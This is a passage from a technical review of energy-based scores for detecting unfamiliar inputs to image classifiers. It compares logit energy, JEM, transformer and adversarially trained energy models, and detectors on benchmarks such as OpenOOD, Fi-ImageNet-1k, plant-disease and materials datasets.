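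The guarantee covers only GEM, not the energy of ordinary logits, and it concerns the density of activations rather than images. Even in simulations that satisfied the assumptions, GEM missed more outliers as the number of dimensions rose from 100 to 1,000 and as the number of classes rose from 10 to 100. Extra classes made detection harder because the class centres were a distance r from the centre of the outliers but √2 × r from one another. Each added class therefore raised the average score of outliers (before taking the logarithm) by more than that of normal inputs.

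On CIFAR-100, GEM missed 57.03% of outliers, compared with 73.60% for plain energy. On CIFAR-10, GEM missed more than plain energy, 37.21% against 33.01%. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the distance to the nearest class and, as Morteza and Li prove, does not match the density. It missed nearly the same shares as GEM, 57.01% on CIFAR-100 and 36.96% on CIFAR-10. The gain on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from measuring distances between activations, and matching the density exactly added nothing measurable.

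### Familiar features instead of probable inputs

Dietterich and Guyer explain the success of logit-based detectors without referring to probability density. A network learns features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so its logits, which are weighted sums of the features, are smaller. According to their familiarity hypothesis, the detector mainly responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They study the largest logit, which mostly determines the energy.

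In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features had activations above 1 on images of known classes, compared with about six on images of the other four classes. In a closer test, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the objects in photographs to find which features responded to them. They then scored 857 images of unfamiliar objects. Nearly all of the variation in the score came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the predicted class's logit. In the image with the smallest top logit, weak responses from these features lowered that logit by 6.2 from its usual level, and all other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

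They also predicted that training on extra classes would improve detection by producing better features. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes distinguished them from ten unseen classes with an AUROC of 75.7%. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised this to 88.6%, although the score still used only the logits of the original ten. The known classes, and therefore the density of normal images, were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the features.

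Another prediction was that hiding the familiar object in an image would make the image look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because a photograph with a large blurred patch is also improbable among normal images, so a density-based detector might flag it too.

A related explanation uses the feature norm, which measures the overall size of the activations. A smaller norm produces smaller logits. If the final layer adds no constants, halving the activations changes the logits from (10, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 0.5) and raises the energy from −10.0 to −5.0. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*, argue that the norm equals the largest logit of a classifier hidden within the layer, and so separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs as classifier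 confidence does. In their experiments, weight decay reduced the norms overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs remained.

The feature norm is not a reliable measure of familiarity either. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters strongly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that feature norms vary between models and can violate the assumptions of norm-based detectors, so these detectors may need special training.

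### What does energy fine-tuning estimate?

Energy fine-tuning sets the level of the logits directly, but lowering E(x) in this way need not raise p(x). Wu and colleagues argue that Z is constant only while the classifier is fixed, so fine-tuning changes Z as well. They estimated Z from a large set of benchmark images during fine-tuning and found that it fluctuated strongly.

Their alternative loss uses the energy difference between normal images and altered ones, such as rotated or blurred images, so log Z cancels. Compared with the two-margin penalty on the same kind of altered images, it raised the average AUROC from 83.32% to 88.03% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.22% to 96.30% on CIFAR-10.

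Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what the two-margin penalty estimates when a model minimises it perfectly. Consider all the training examples that look like x, and let q(x) be the probability that such an example is a normal image and not a training outlier. For energies between the margins, the expected penalty is

q(x) × (E − m_in)² + (1 − q(x)) × (m_out − E)²

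Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives their Theorem 3:

E(x) = q(x) × m_in + (1 − q(x)) × m_out

The best energy is an average of the two margins, weighted by q(x). With margins of −23 and −5, it is −21.2 when q(x) is 0.9, −14 when q(x) is 0.5, and −6.8 when q(x) is 0.1. An ideal binary classifier trained to separate normal images from outliers would output q(x). The best energy is a linear function of q(x), so both detectors rank inputs in the same order.

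In the proof, an ideal model can minimise the classification loss and the penalty at once because it is free to shift all the logits. Real networks share weights between the two tasks, and in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, energy fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100.

An energy that tracks q(x) can still order inputs very differently from their density, because q(x) depends on the choice of outliers. Suppose normal images and training outliers are weighted equally, and one image has a density of 10⁻⁶ among normal images and 10⁻⁸ among the outliers. Then q(x) is about 0.99 and the energy is −22.8. Another image has a density of 10⁻² in both groups, so its q(x) is 0.5 and its energy is −14. The monitor rates the second image as more anomalous because its energy is higher, even though its density among normal images is ten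 thousand times greater.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods in practice, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training outliers. The table shows the percentage of test outliers each method missed when it accepted 95% of normal images. The binary classifier shares its internal layers with the image classifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers |
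|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 53.01 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 80.55 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.59 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 92.76 |
| Binary classifier | 19.56 | 77.50 | 31.86 | 95.25 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.20 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 84.64 |

On average, energy fine-tuning and the binary classifier perform similarly, as the theorem suggests. Both missed more outliers from the other CIFAR collection than the ordinary classifier's softmax confidence did. Outlier Exposure did better on these outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal score combines q(x) with the classifier's confidence in its label, so the score depends less on how well the training outliers match later ones.

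Using confidence has its own drawback, which they illustrate with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country. Half of the photographs show the side that is the same in all countries, so the best prediction for them gives every country equal probability. Outlier Exposure with poker chips as the outliers trains the network to give those same equal probabilities to chips, so its confidence cannot distinguish a chip from a coin showing the common side. A binary classifier can distinguish them, and the theorem implies that energy fine-tuning can too.

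### Would the true density be a good score?

Even an exact density may not detect anomalous images well. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates normal images from uniform random noise. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to flag photographs of unfamiliar objects. When they trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 images from noise, it did so perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other sets of outliers was 45.90%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This does not show how well an exact density would work, because the training task is so easy that the network learns almost nothing about natural images and falls far short of the ideal classifier.

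The more basic difficulty is that detection usually concerns what an image shows, while density also depends on properties such as the feature norm. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat, which belongs to a familiar class but may have an unusually high feature norm. A density-based monitor could reject the picture for that reason alone.

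## What does a separately trained energy model add?

A separately trained energy model includes the energy itself in its loss, unlike an ordinary classifier. It can be any network that maps an input to a single number, so it can also monitor a system that has no logits. However, it is much harder to train than a classifier, and so far its detection results have mostly been worse than those of the plain logit score.

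### Lower the data, raise the samples

Under the density formula given earlier, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, making the training data more probable means lowering their energy relative to everything else. The gradient of the log-likelihood is a difference between two averages, and each training step tries to reduce

average energy of the training data − average energy of samples from the model

where a sample from the model is an input drawn with the probability that the model currently gives it.

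Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, and each starts with an energy of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/3. The training data contain A half the time, B half the time and C never. A training step of size 1 adds to each energy the model's probability for that input minus its frequency in the data. The energies of A and B fall by 1/6 and C's rises by 1/3, which cuts C's probability from 33% to about 23%. Training stops once the model's probabilities match the data, because the energy changes are then zero.

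Researchers can't list every possible image, so they draw samples from the model instead. The usual method, Langevin sampling, starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the image slightly towards lower energy, adding fresh noise at each step. With enough small steps, the samples follow the model's distribution, but in practice researchers stop earlier.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) describe the difficulties of training an energy model in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. At their step size, correct sampling would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to pixels that range from −1 to 1. That would overwhelm the image, so they used 0.01, and the sampler no longer draws from the model's true distribution. Each sampling step took about as much computation as a training step for an ordinary classifier. When they started from noise every time, they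 needed at least 80 steps for stable training, and even those runs eventually diverged. Continuing from stored samples cut this to 20 steps but made training less stable.

Their models regularly diverged. Occasionally a stored sample had a far higher energy than the rest, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others, which ruined the model. Clipping gradients or energies either failed to fix this or harmed the results, so they lowered the learning rate, took more sampling steps, or restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed. It is also hard to tell whether such a model is learning, because the likelihood depends on Z, which nobody can compute.

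### JEM: a classifier trained as a density

Grathwohl and colleagues' model, JEM (joint energy-based model), is a classifier with an extra term in its loss. They split the log probability of an image and its label into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

JEM's training loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary classification objective, and the second trains the energy computed from the logits, using Langevin samples. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits therefore changes the loss, which it doesn't do in ordinary classifier training. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against about 93.6% for the same architecture trained normally.

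Liu and colleagues later compared JEM's results with their own. The table combines results from both papers for models trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and Glow is a generative model that computes exact densities.

| Score | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 5 | 55 | 57 |
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
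| JEM, softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 99 | 94 | 100 |

JEM's density and the plain energy score apply the same formula to the logits of differently trained networks. On house numbers, the network trained to make that formula a density reached 67%, while the one trained only to classify reached 91%. A gap of a few points would mean little because the networks came from different research groups, but this gap is 24 points. JEM's softmax confidence also beat its density on all three sets, and both of those scores come from the same network. Energy fine-tuning had the further advantage of training on outliers, which JEM's training did not include.

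Liu and colleagues' table is less reliable for the other generative models. Their Glow figures match the softmax results in Grathwohl and colleagues' paper, not the density results. They list 64% for house numbers, while the density of that version of Glow reached 7%.

JEM's density caught some inputs that its softmax confidence missed. On images of uniform random noise, the density reached 100%, against 41% for the confidence. But the density also responded to things that have little to do with whether an object is familiar. The hundred JEM-generated images with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the high-density images had white backgrounds.

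### Why a good density can still mislead

An AUROC of 5% means that Glow almost always rated a house number as more normal than a CIFAR-10 picture. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that comparing likelihoods (the densities a model assigns) cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. They showed that for one family of Glow models, the reversal on these two datasets would persist whatever the parameters, so longer training could not remove it. They suspected that the models they tested capture low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the picture.

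Such reversals happen easily in high dimensions. If a model treats each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized image as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the image with the highest density is all zeros, a flat grey square. A typical sample has a log density about 1,536 lower, yet the model would practically never produce the grey square, because almost all of its probability lies in the much larger region further out. Images that vary half as much around the same average also have a higher log density than typical samples, by about 1,152. A monitor that flags low density would pass the grey square and these low-variation images, and would flag normal images first. Glow behaved like this on constant images, where its AUROC was 0%.

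Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh raised a deeper objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). Density depends on how the data are represented, so even a perfect model can rank inputs differently when the same information is stored differently. Suppose an input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The value 0.9 has density 1.8 and the value 0.3 has density 0.6, so 0.3 looks more anomalous. If x³ is stored instead, no information is lost, and the exact new density is the old one divided by the slope 3x². That gives 0.74 for the input with brightness 0.9 and 2.22 for the one with brightness 0.3, so the brighter input now looks more anomalous.

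### Ratios and typicality

A likelihood ratio avoids this objection. It divides the density under the model by the density under a second model. A change of representation divides both densities by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. If the second density in the brightness example is uniform over x, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.6 both before and after the change. However, somebody has to choose the second model, and that choice determines what counts as anomalous. The energy fine-tuning described earlier involves a similar choice of training outliers, since its ideal score depends on the ratio between the densities of normal images and those outliers.

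Elflein's master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), reviews several such replies. Ren and colleagues found that the background of an image heavily affects its likelihood and proposed a ratio to correct for this. Serrà and colleagues corrected for the complexity of the input. Others test for typicality, or whether an input lies in the region where the model's samples usually fall. In the bell-curve example, such a test would reject the grey square because its density is too high.

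Most of this work used models that compute exact likelihoods, which energy-based models cannot do. A ratio can still work, because the unknown Z shifts every log score by the same amount and so does not change the ranking. In Elflein's experiments on tabular and image data, plain energy-based models did not outperform other density estimators on most datasets, so there is little reason to expect energy-based models to avoid the underlying problem.

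Grathwohl and colleagues tried a similar test to the typicality test that takes less computation. They expected the density around an atypical high-density image to change sharply, so they scored each image by the size of the gradient of log p(x), treating large gradients as anomalous. This raised JEM's AUROC from 67% to 83% on house numbers and from 67% to 82% on CIFAR-100. But the reasoning doesn't hold in general. In the bell-curve example, the gradient at the grey square is exactly zero, so the grey square would rank as the most normal image of all. With Glow, the gradient score reached 95% on house numbers but only 29% on CelebA.

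### The Transformer Energy-Based Model

For years, models trained on their own samples worked only on small images. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, reported one that works on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM) works on compressed images. A frozen autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion first reduces each image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, which makes sampling much easier. A 28-layer transformer with 609 million parameters then processes the result. Small output networks at several depths each produce an energy, and the score is the sum of these energies. When Lee and colleagues generated images from one output at a time, the early output produced local texture, the middle one produced the layout of objects, and the last one produced only coarse meaning.

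The main loss is the contrast described above, with 40 sampling steps and a penalty on every squared energy to stop the values from drifting. Another term pulls the network's internal features towards those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, for real images only. Adding this term to a smaller version of TEM more than halved the measured distance between generated and real images.

The penalty affects what the energy measures. Let q be the share of real images among the real images and model samples that look like x. If we ignore the loss's other terms and use the penalty weight of 1 that Lee and colleagues chose, the best energy is ½ − q, which is −0.4 where 90% of such images are real and +0.4 where 10% are. This energy depends on how common images like x are among real images relative to the model's own samples, and it is not a log density. Energy fine-tuning relies on a similar comparison,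 but with collected outliers in place of model samples.

To test detection, Lee and colleagues used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as normal data and four common outlier datasets. They had hidden the class label 15% of the time during training, so TEM could score an unlabelled image in a single pass. They compared TEM with three diffusion-type image generators. These don't output an energy, so their score was their error in predicting the noise (or a related quantity) in a partly noised image, also in a single pass.

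| Outliers | TEM, AUROC (%) | DiT | SiT | SiT with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.4 | 77.7 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Textures | 68.7 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Places365 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| SUN | 64.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 71.7 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 54.9 |

TEM had the best average, although DiT beat it on Places365. The last column is evidence that TEM's advantage does not come from DINOv2, because the third generator learned from the same features and did no better on average than the version without them.

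These are weak baselines for a monitor, and Lee and colleagues did not include a classifier among them. In the tests by Hassan and colleagues described earlier, plain logit energy from a ResNet-50 averaged 87.05% on outliers from the same four collections. Differences in set-up could explain some of that 15-point gap, but probably not most of it. On the two sets of scenes, TEM ranked more than a third of the pairs of normal and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

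### Adversarial training instead of sampling

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, avoid Langevin sampling. They build on *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022). They repeatedly adjust collected outlier images to lower their energy, without adding noise, and then train the network to distinguish the results from real images. They also train the classifier on adversarially altered images.

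The new loss pushes less on an image's energy once that energy has moved far enough in the right direction. A real image with an energy of −5 gets a weight of about 0.007, so training hardly lowers its energy any further. In JEM, the push stays at full strength and energies can diverge. Yin and colleagues report that none of their runs diverged, and the method scaled to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

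In exchange, they give up the density. They prove that an ideal model would assign an energy of 0 to every image that can occur in the data, however rare, and an energy of at least 0 to everything else. Changing the representation doesn't change which images can occur, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply here. But an image that cannot occur in the data can also get an energy of 0, so even an ideal model isn't guaranteed to flag it.

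The model generally detected outliers less well than RATIO, an earlier method that trains a classifier to be unconfident around outliers. The gap remained when Yin and colleagues used the same image alterations in both parts of their training. They attribute it to the training objective, which favours generating good images over detecting outliers. Accuracy was also lower than with adversarial training alone, at 65.76% compared with 72.16% on CIFAR-100.

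### Cost, data and independence

| Method | Training | Additional data or models | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | None beyond the classifier | None | One sum over the logits |
| JEM | About 36 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 | None | One sum over the logits |
| TEM | About 6 days on four H200 GPUs for ImageNet | Frozen autoencoder; DINOv2 during training | The autoencoder's encoder and a pass through a 609-million-parameter network |
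| Yin and colleagues' method | 2.4 hours on four GPUs to 20 hours on eight for ImageNet, after adversarial training | Outlier images, or random noise with poorer image generation | One sum over the logits |

Sampling still takes up most of TEM's training compute. Each image requires the equivalent of about 95 forward passes per training step, 80 of them for sampling, compared with 3 for a diffusion model. But TEM needs so many fewer steps that it used less than a quarter of DiT's total training compute. Training compute is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2019, at least for an organisation that can already afford to train an image generator.

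A separate energy model can be trained without outliers, which is an advantage where they are scarce, but the logit score doesn't need them either. Even energy fine-tuning doesn't require collected outliers, since Wu and colleagues use transformed copies of the training images instead.

The better argument for a separate model is its independence from the system it monitors. JEM and Yin and colleagues' network are classifiers, so an operator who wants their energies must replace or retrain the monitored system. JEM also offers little protection from attackers. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. TEM can run beside any image system, including one whose owner does not reveal its logits, and a flaw in that system's features need not affect the monitor.

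A separately trained monitor has no information about the classifier's weaknesses, so it may flag a harmless change of background and pass an image that the classifier gets wrong. It is also not fully independent if it relies on someone else's encoder. Two images that the autoencoder compresses to the same numbers get the same energy, even if the classifier's outputs for them are very different.

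A separate energy model is easiest to justify when no logit score is available, as with a controller that outputs a steering angle. Training it requires only examples of what should have low energy, which can be photographs, permitted movements or acceptable requests.

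## How well does the score find unfamiliar inputs on current benchmarks?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who chose their own classifiers and outliers. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD to put every detector through the same test. On its ImageNet version, plain energy does better than softmax confidence on some networks and clearly worse on others.

### The OpenOOD protocol

In the ImageNet test, a detector has to separate 45,000 normal images from five sets of outliers. The two near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures checked by hand for *In or Out?*. The three far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and the varied photographs of OpenImage-O. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

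Some earlier papers tuned their detectors on the same outliers they used for the final test, which inflates their results. OpenOOD sets aside separate images for tuning, which for ImageNet are 5,000 normal images and 1,763 outliers. If a method trains on outliers, they must come from different categories than the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, so detectors could learn the test categories in advance.

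A stricter version of the test, called full-spectrum detection, adds altered pictures of familiar objects, such as blurry photos of dogs, to the normal images that a detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues found this version much harder for all current methods. It is closer to the images a camera captures in use, but most papers report results only for the standard version.

### The ranking changes with the network

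Gursoy and Mansard ran 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. Two are convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet), and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Each AUROC in the table is the average of a near score and a far score, so the two near sets together count for as much as the three far ones.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
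|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 | 82.27 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 | 80.69 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 92.83 | 83.82 | 84.97 | 86.23 |
| ReAct | 85.52 | 83.62 | 77.48 | 81.93 | 82.14 |
| DICE | 82.01 | 81.17 | 73.84 | 54.46 | 72.87 |
| SCALE | 88.94 | 91.08 | 66.97 | 70.66 | 79.41 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 90.33 | 82.46 | 80.49 | 83.48 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 90.24 | 84.93 | 84.22 | 85.44 |

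The energy score beats softmax confidence by two points on ResNet-50 and five on RegNet, but trails it by nine on ViT-B/16 and four on Swin-T. By mean performance, it ranks tenth of the 15 detectors, below softmax confidence, which it was meant to replace.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, energy flags 38% of normal images on RegNet and 89% on ViT-B/16. Softmax confidence flags 47% and 67%, respectively. These false-alarm rates would all be too high for a monitor that interrupts a system, although few operators would insist on catching 95% of such difficult outliers.

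GEN's results are the hardest to reconcile with the case for energy. GEN measures how widely the softmax probabilities spread over the classes, so it ignores the overall level of the logits. The main argument for energy in 2020 was that it uses this level, yet GEN does better on all four networks and takes about as little compute.

The methods that reshape a network's activations or weights before computing the energy depend even more on the network. SCALE is the best detector on ResNet-50, six points above plain energy, but on ViT-B/16 it is almost four points below plain energy. ASH falls from 86.96% on ResNet-50 to 52.38% on ViT-B/16, which is close to guessing. Researchers developed these methods largely on convolutional networks, so the gains reported there are weak evidence of how well the methods work on transformers.

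Detectors that use the network's internal features are more consistent. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training images. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. CADRef compares an input's features with those typical of its predicted class. It has the highest mean of any detector, 87.12%, and is the best on both transformers. All three need features from the training images during set-up, and KNN must also store and search the features of 1.28 million images while it runs. Gursoy and Mansard designed their own detector, TriScore, mainly for adversarial inputs. It has a mean of 82.67% and ranks below seven of the existing detectors.

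### Outliers from inside ImageNet

When outliers come from another collection, a detector may distinguish them from normal images by lighting, framing or file processing rather than by content. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for outliers among ImageNet's own validation images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped when they disagreed.

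The annotators confirmed 655 images as outliers. One was labelled an electric ray in ImageNet but shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not decide about the remaining 980. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had declared to be outside ImageNet, 197 contained an ImageNet object.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives averages over the eight classifiers. Here, an outlier counts as missed if it passes when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

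| Detector | Missed outliers (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| GEN | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| ReAct | 75.2 | 71.6 |
| SCALE | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| DICE | 90.4 | 55.5 |
| ASH | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3 | 79.6 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ scales every image's features to the same length, then compares their distance to the nearest class with their distance to the training data as a whole. Mahalanobis detectors missed the fewest outliers on six of the eight classifiers. Reshaping did badly again, and SCALE fell below chance on one transformer, with an AUROC of 46.7%.

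By these averages, energy has the fourth-lowest share of missed outliers among the 21 detectors but ranks fourteenth for AUROC. It misses fewer outliers than softmax confidence on seven of the eight classifiers but has a lower AUROC on five. The share of missed outliers matters more for a monitor that can flag only about 5% of normal images, so energy may be a better choice there than its AUROC suggests, although it still missed almost three quarters of these outliers.

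Even the best pairing of classifier and detector missed 64.4% of these images. The test is deliberately hard, because people had already mistaken all of the images for members of ImageNet classes. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, so some of these objects may not be entirely new to the classifiers. With only 655 images, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about four points.

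Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written class names. One of these, SigLIP2, missed 71.8% of the outliers when given only the ImageNet names. When it was also given about 20 similar but different categories for each class, suggested by a language model, it missed 51.3%. Given the outliers' true names, it missed 6.0%. The model's features therefore contained most of the information needed to find the outliers, but the detectors could not make full use of it without those names.

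### Mislabelled test images

The older outlier collections contain many pictures of ImageNet objects. The benchmark counts a miss when a detector correctly accepts one of these pictures.

Suppose 40 of every 100 images labelled as outliers are actually normal. Detector A misses 10% of the real outliers and accepts 95% of the mislabelled normal images, so its measured miss rate is 6 + 38 = 44%. Detector B misses 14% of the real outliers and accepts 80% of the mislabelled normal images, so its measured miss rate is 8.4 + 32 = 40.4%. Detector B gets the lower measured miss rate even though it is worse at both catching real outliers and accepting normal images.

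*In or Out?*, by Rozumnyi and colleagues, took samples of 400 images from each of 11 popular outlier sets and removed any that contained ImageNet objects. This left only 208 images from SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near sets, and 153 from Places. With EVA02, the most accurate classifier tested, and the best detector for each set, the average share of missed outliers was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On Species, a set of plant and animal photographs, the share fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

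The best detector also changed on seven of the 11 sets, including SSB-hard, where plain energy replaced ViM. These changes are weak evidence about any one detector because the cleaned samples are small. With 208 images, a miss rate of 24% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and picking the best of 21 detectors tends to select one that did well by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall in the average. Older results therefore tend to understate how well detectors work, and small differences between detectors on uncleaned sets mean little.

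### Leaked classes

Mislabelling familiar inputs as outliers can also reverse a detector's score. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%. The detector switches off parts of a model, records how the model's internal representation changes, and compares those changes with the ones seen on normal documents. The test treated memos as outliers, but the detector was correct to treat them as familiar, because the model had trained on memos and the detector's examples of normal documents included them.

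After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The AUROCs of two standard distance-based detectors also rose, from 55.5% to 93.7% and from 63.4% to 92.4%. Balachandran did not test energy, but training on the memos would presumably affect it too, since training on a class tends to lower the energy of its members.

Balachandran checks for such a leak by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of the normal and outlier groups. If it separates them almost perfectly while ordinary detectors stay below 65%, the outlier class may have leaked into the normal data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

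The check flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of normal and outlier image sets, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. That pair is hard because CIFAR-100's narrow categories cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows, but it has no leak. The standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of leaks, although Balachandran did not examine the large ImageNet near sets. The risk is greater for a team that builds its own test by labelling one of its existing classes "unfamiliar".

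### Plant disease

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested detectors on a practical task, recognising diseases of apple leaves. The data were 15,675 photographs in five classes, and the classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The outliers were images of cars, textures and flowers. Flowers matter most here because they could easily appear in a grower's photographs. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

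| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy | No | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
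| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Plain energy comes sixth of the seven methods on average. Compared with softmax confidence, it gains 3.4 points on cars and almost nothing on textures, and does slightly worse on flowers, though Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. Its AUROC on flowers is 40.4%, so the monitor would rate a flower as more normal than an apple leaf more often than not. Shah's text gives softmax confidence an AUROC of 58% on flowers, but the table gives 41.5%, so the exact value is uncertain.

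Energy fine-tuning changed this completely, but lowered accuracy by about one point. It used 1,600 varied outlier photographs, none from the test sets. Shah set the two margins at the existing classifier's median energies for normal images and for outliers.

Adding an extra class for outliers worked even better. Shah treats this method as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But it used the same 1,600 photographs as energy fine-tuning, so anyone able to fine-tune could also have added the class. The main practical difference is that Shah trained the model with the extra class afresh from the ImageNet weights, whereas fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem also suggests that the two methods have much the same aim.

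As with SigLIP2, the features contained information that the score did not capture. Before any fine-tuning, the distance to the five nearest training images separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%.

### Materials

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, does not rank the energy score. It tests graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links and predict a number such as its refractive index. With a single output f(x), the energy formula reduces to −f(x), so a monitor using it would flag any material with a low predicted refractive index, even if the material is familiar.

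Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors that work on internal features. They divided each dataset by composition or crystal structure, for example into materials with and without oxygen, and treated the larger group as normal and the smaller as outliers. Five properties, four networks and 15 ways of dividing the data gave 264 usable tests. The best detector, which uses similarity to the closest training example, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%, and the worst had 49.6%.

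To find out why, they trained classifiers on labelled features from both groups. For refractive index and shear stiffness, the classifiers reached about 60%, while the detectors averaged 52%, so the features held some information that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, the classifiers also stayed near 50%, so any score computed from those features is unlikely to help, and a different network would be needed.

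Detection is difficult partly because of how outliers are defined. In 111 of the 264 tests, the network's predictions were no worse on outliers than on normal materials, so an alarm would have had little practical value. Detectors did slightly better in the tests where predictions got worse, and the best one averaged 54.9% there. Yu and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the network, such as energy fine-tuning.

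### What does a good rank predict for a new system?

A detector is most likely to keep its rank when the network and the kind of image stay the same. For energy and SCALE on ResNet-50, the results in Gursoy and Mansard's table match, to within rounding, the averages of the near and far AUROCs that Xu and colleagues published three years earlier.

Changing only the images can overturn a benchmark result. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested the same version of CLIP, an image-and-text model, on everyday photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. In the tissue sets, the outliers were tissue types missing from the list of normal ones. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

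| Outliers | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.9 | 98.5 | 93.1 |
| SUN | 90.0 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
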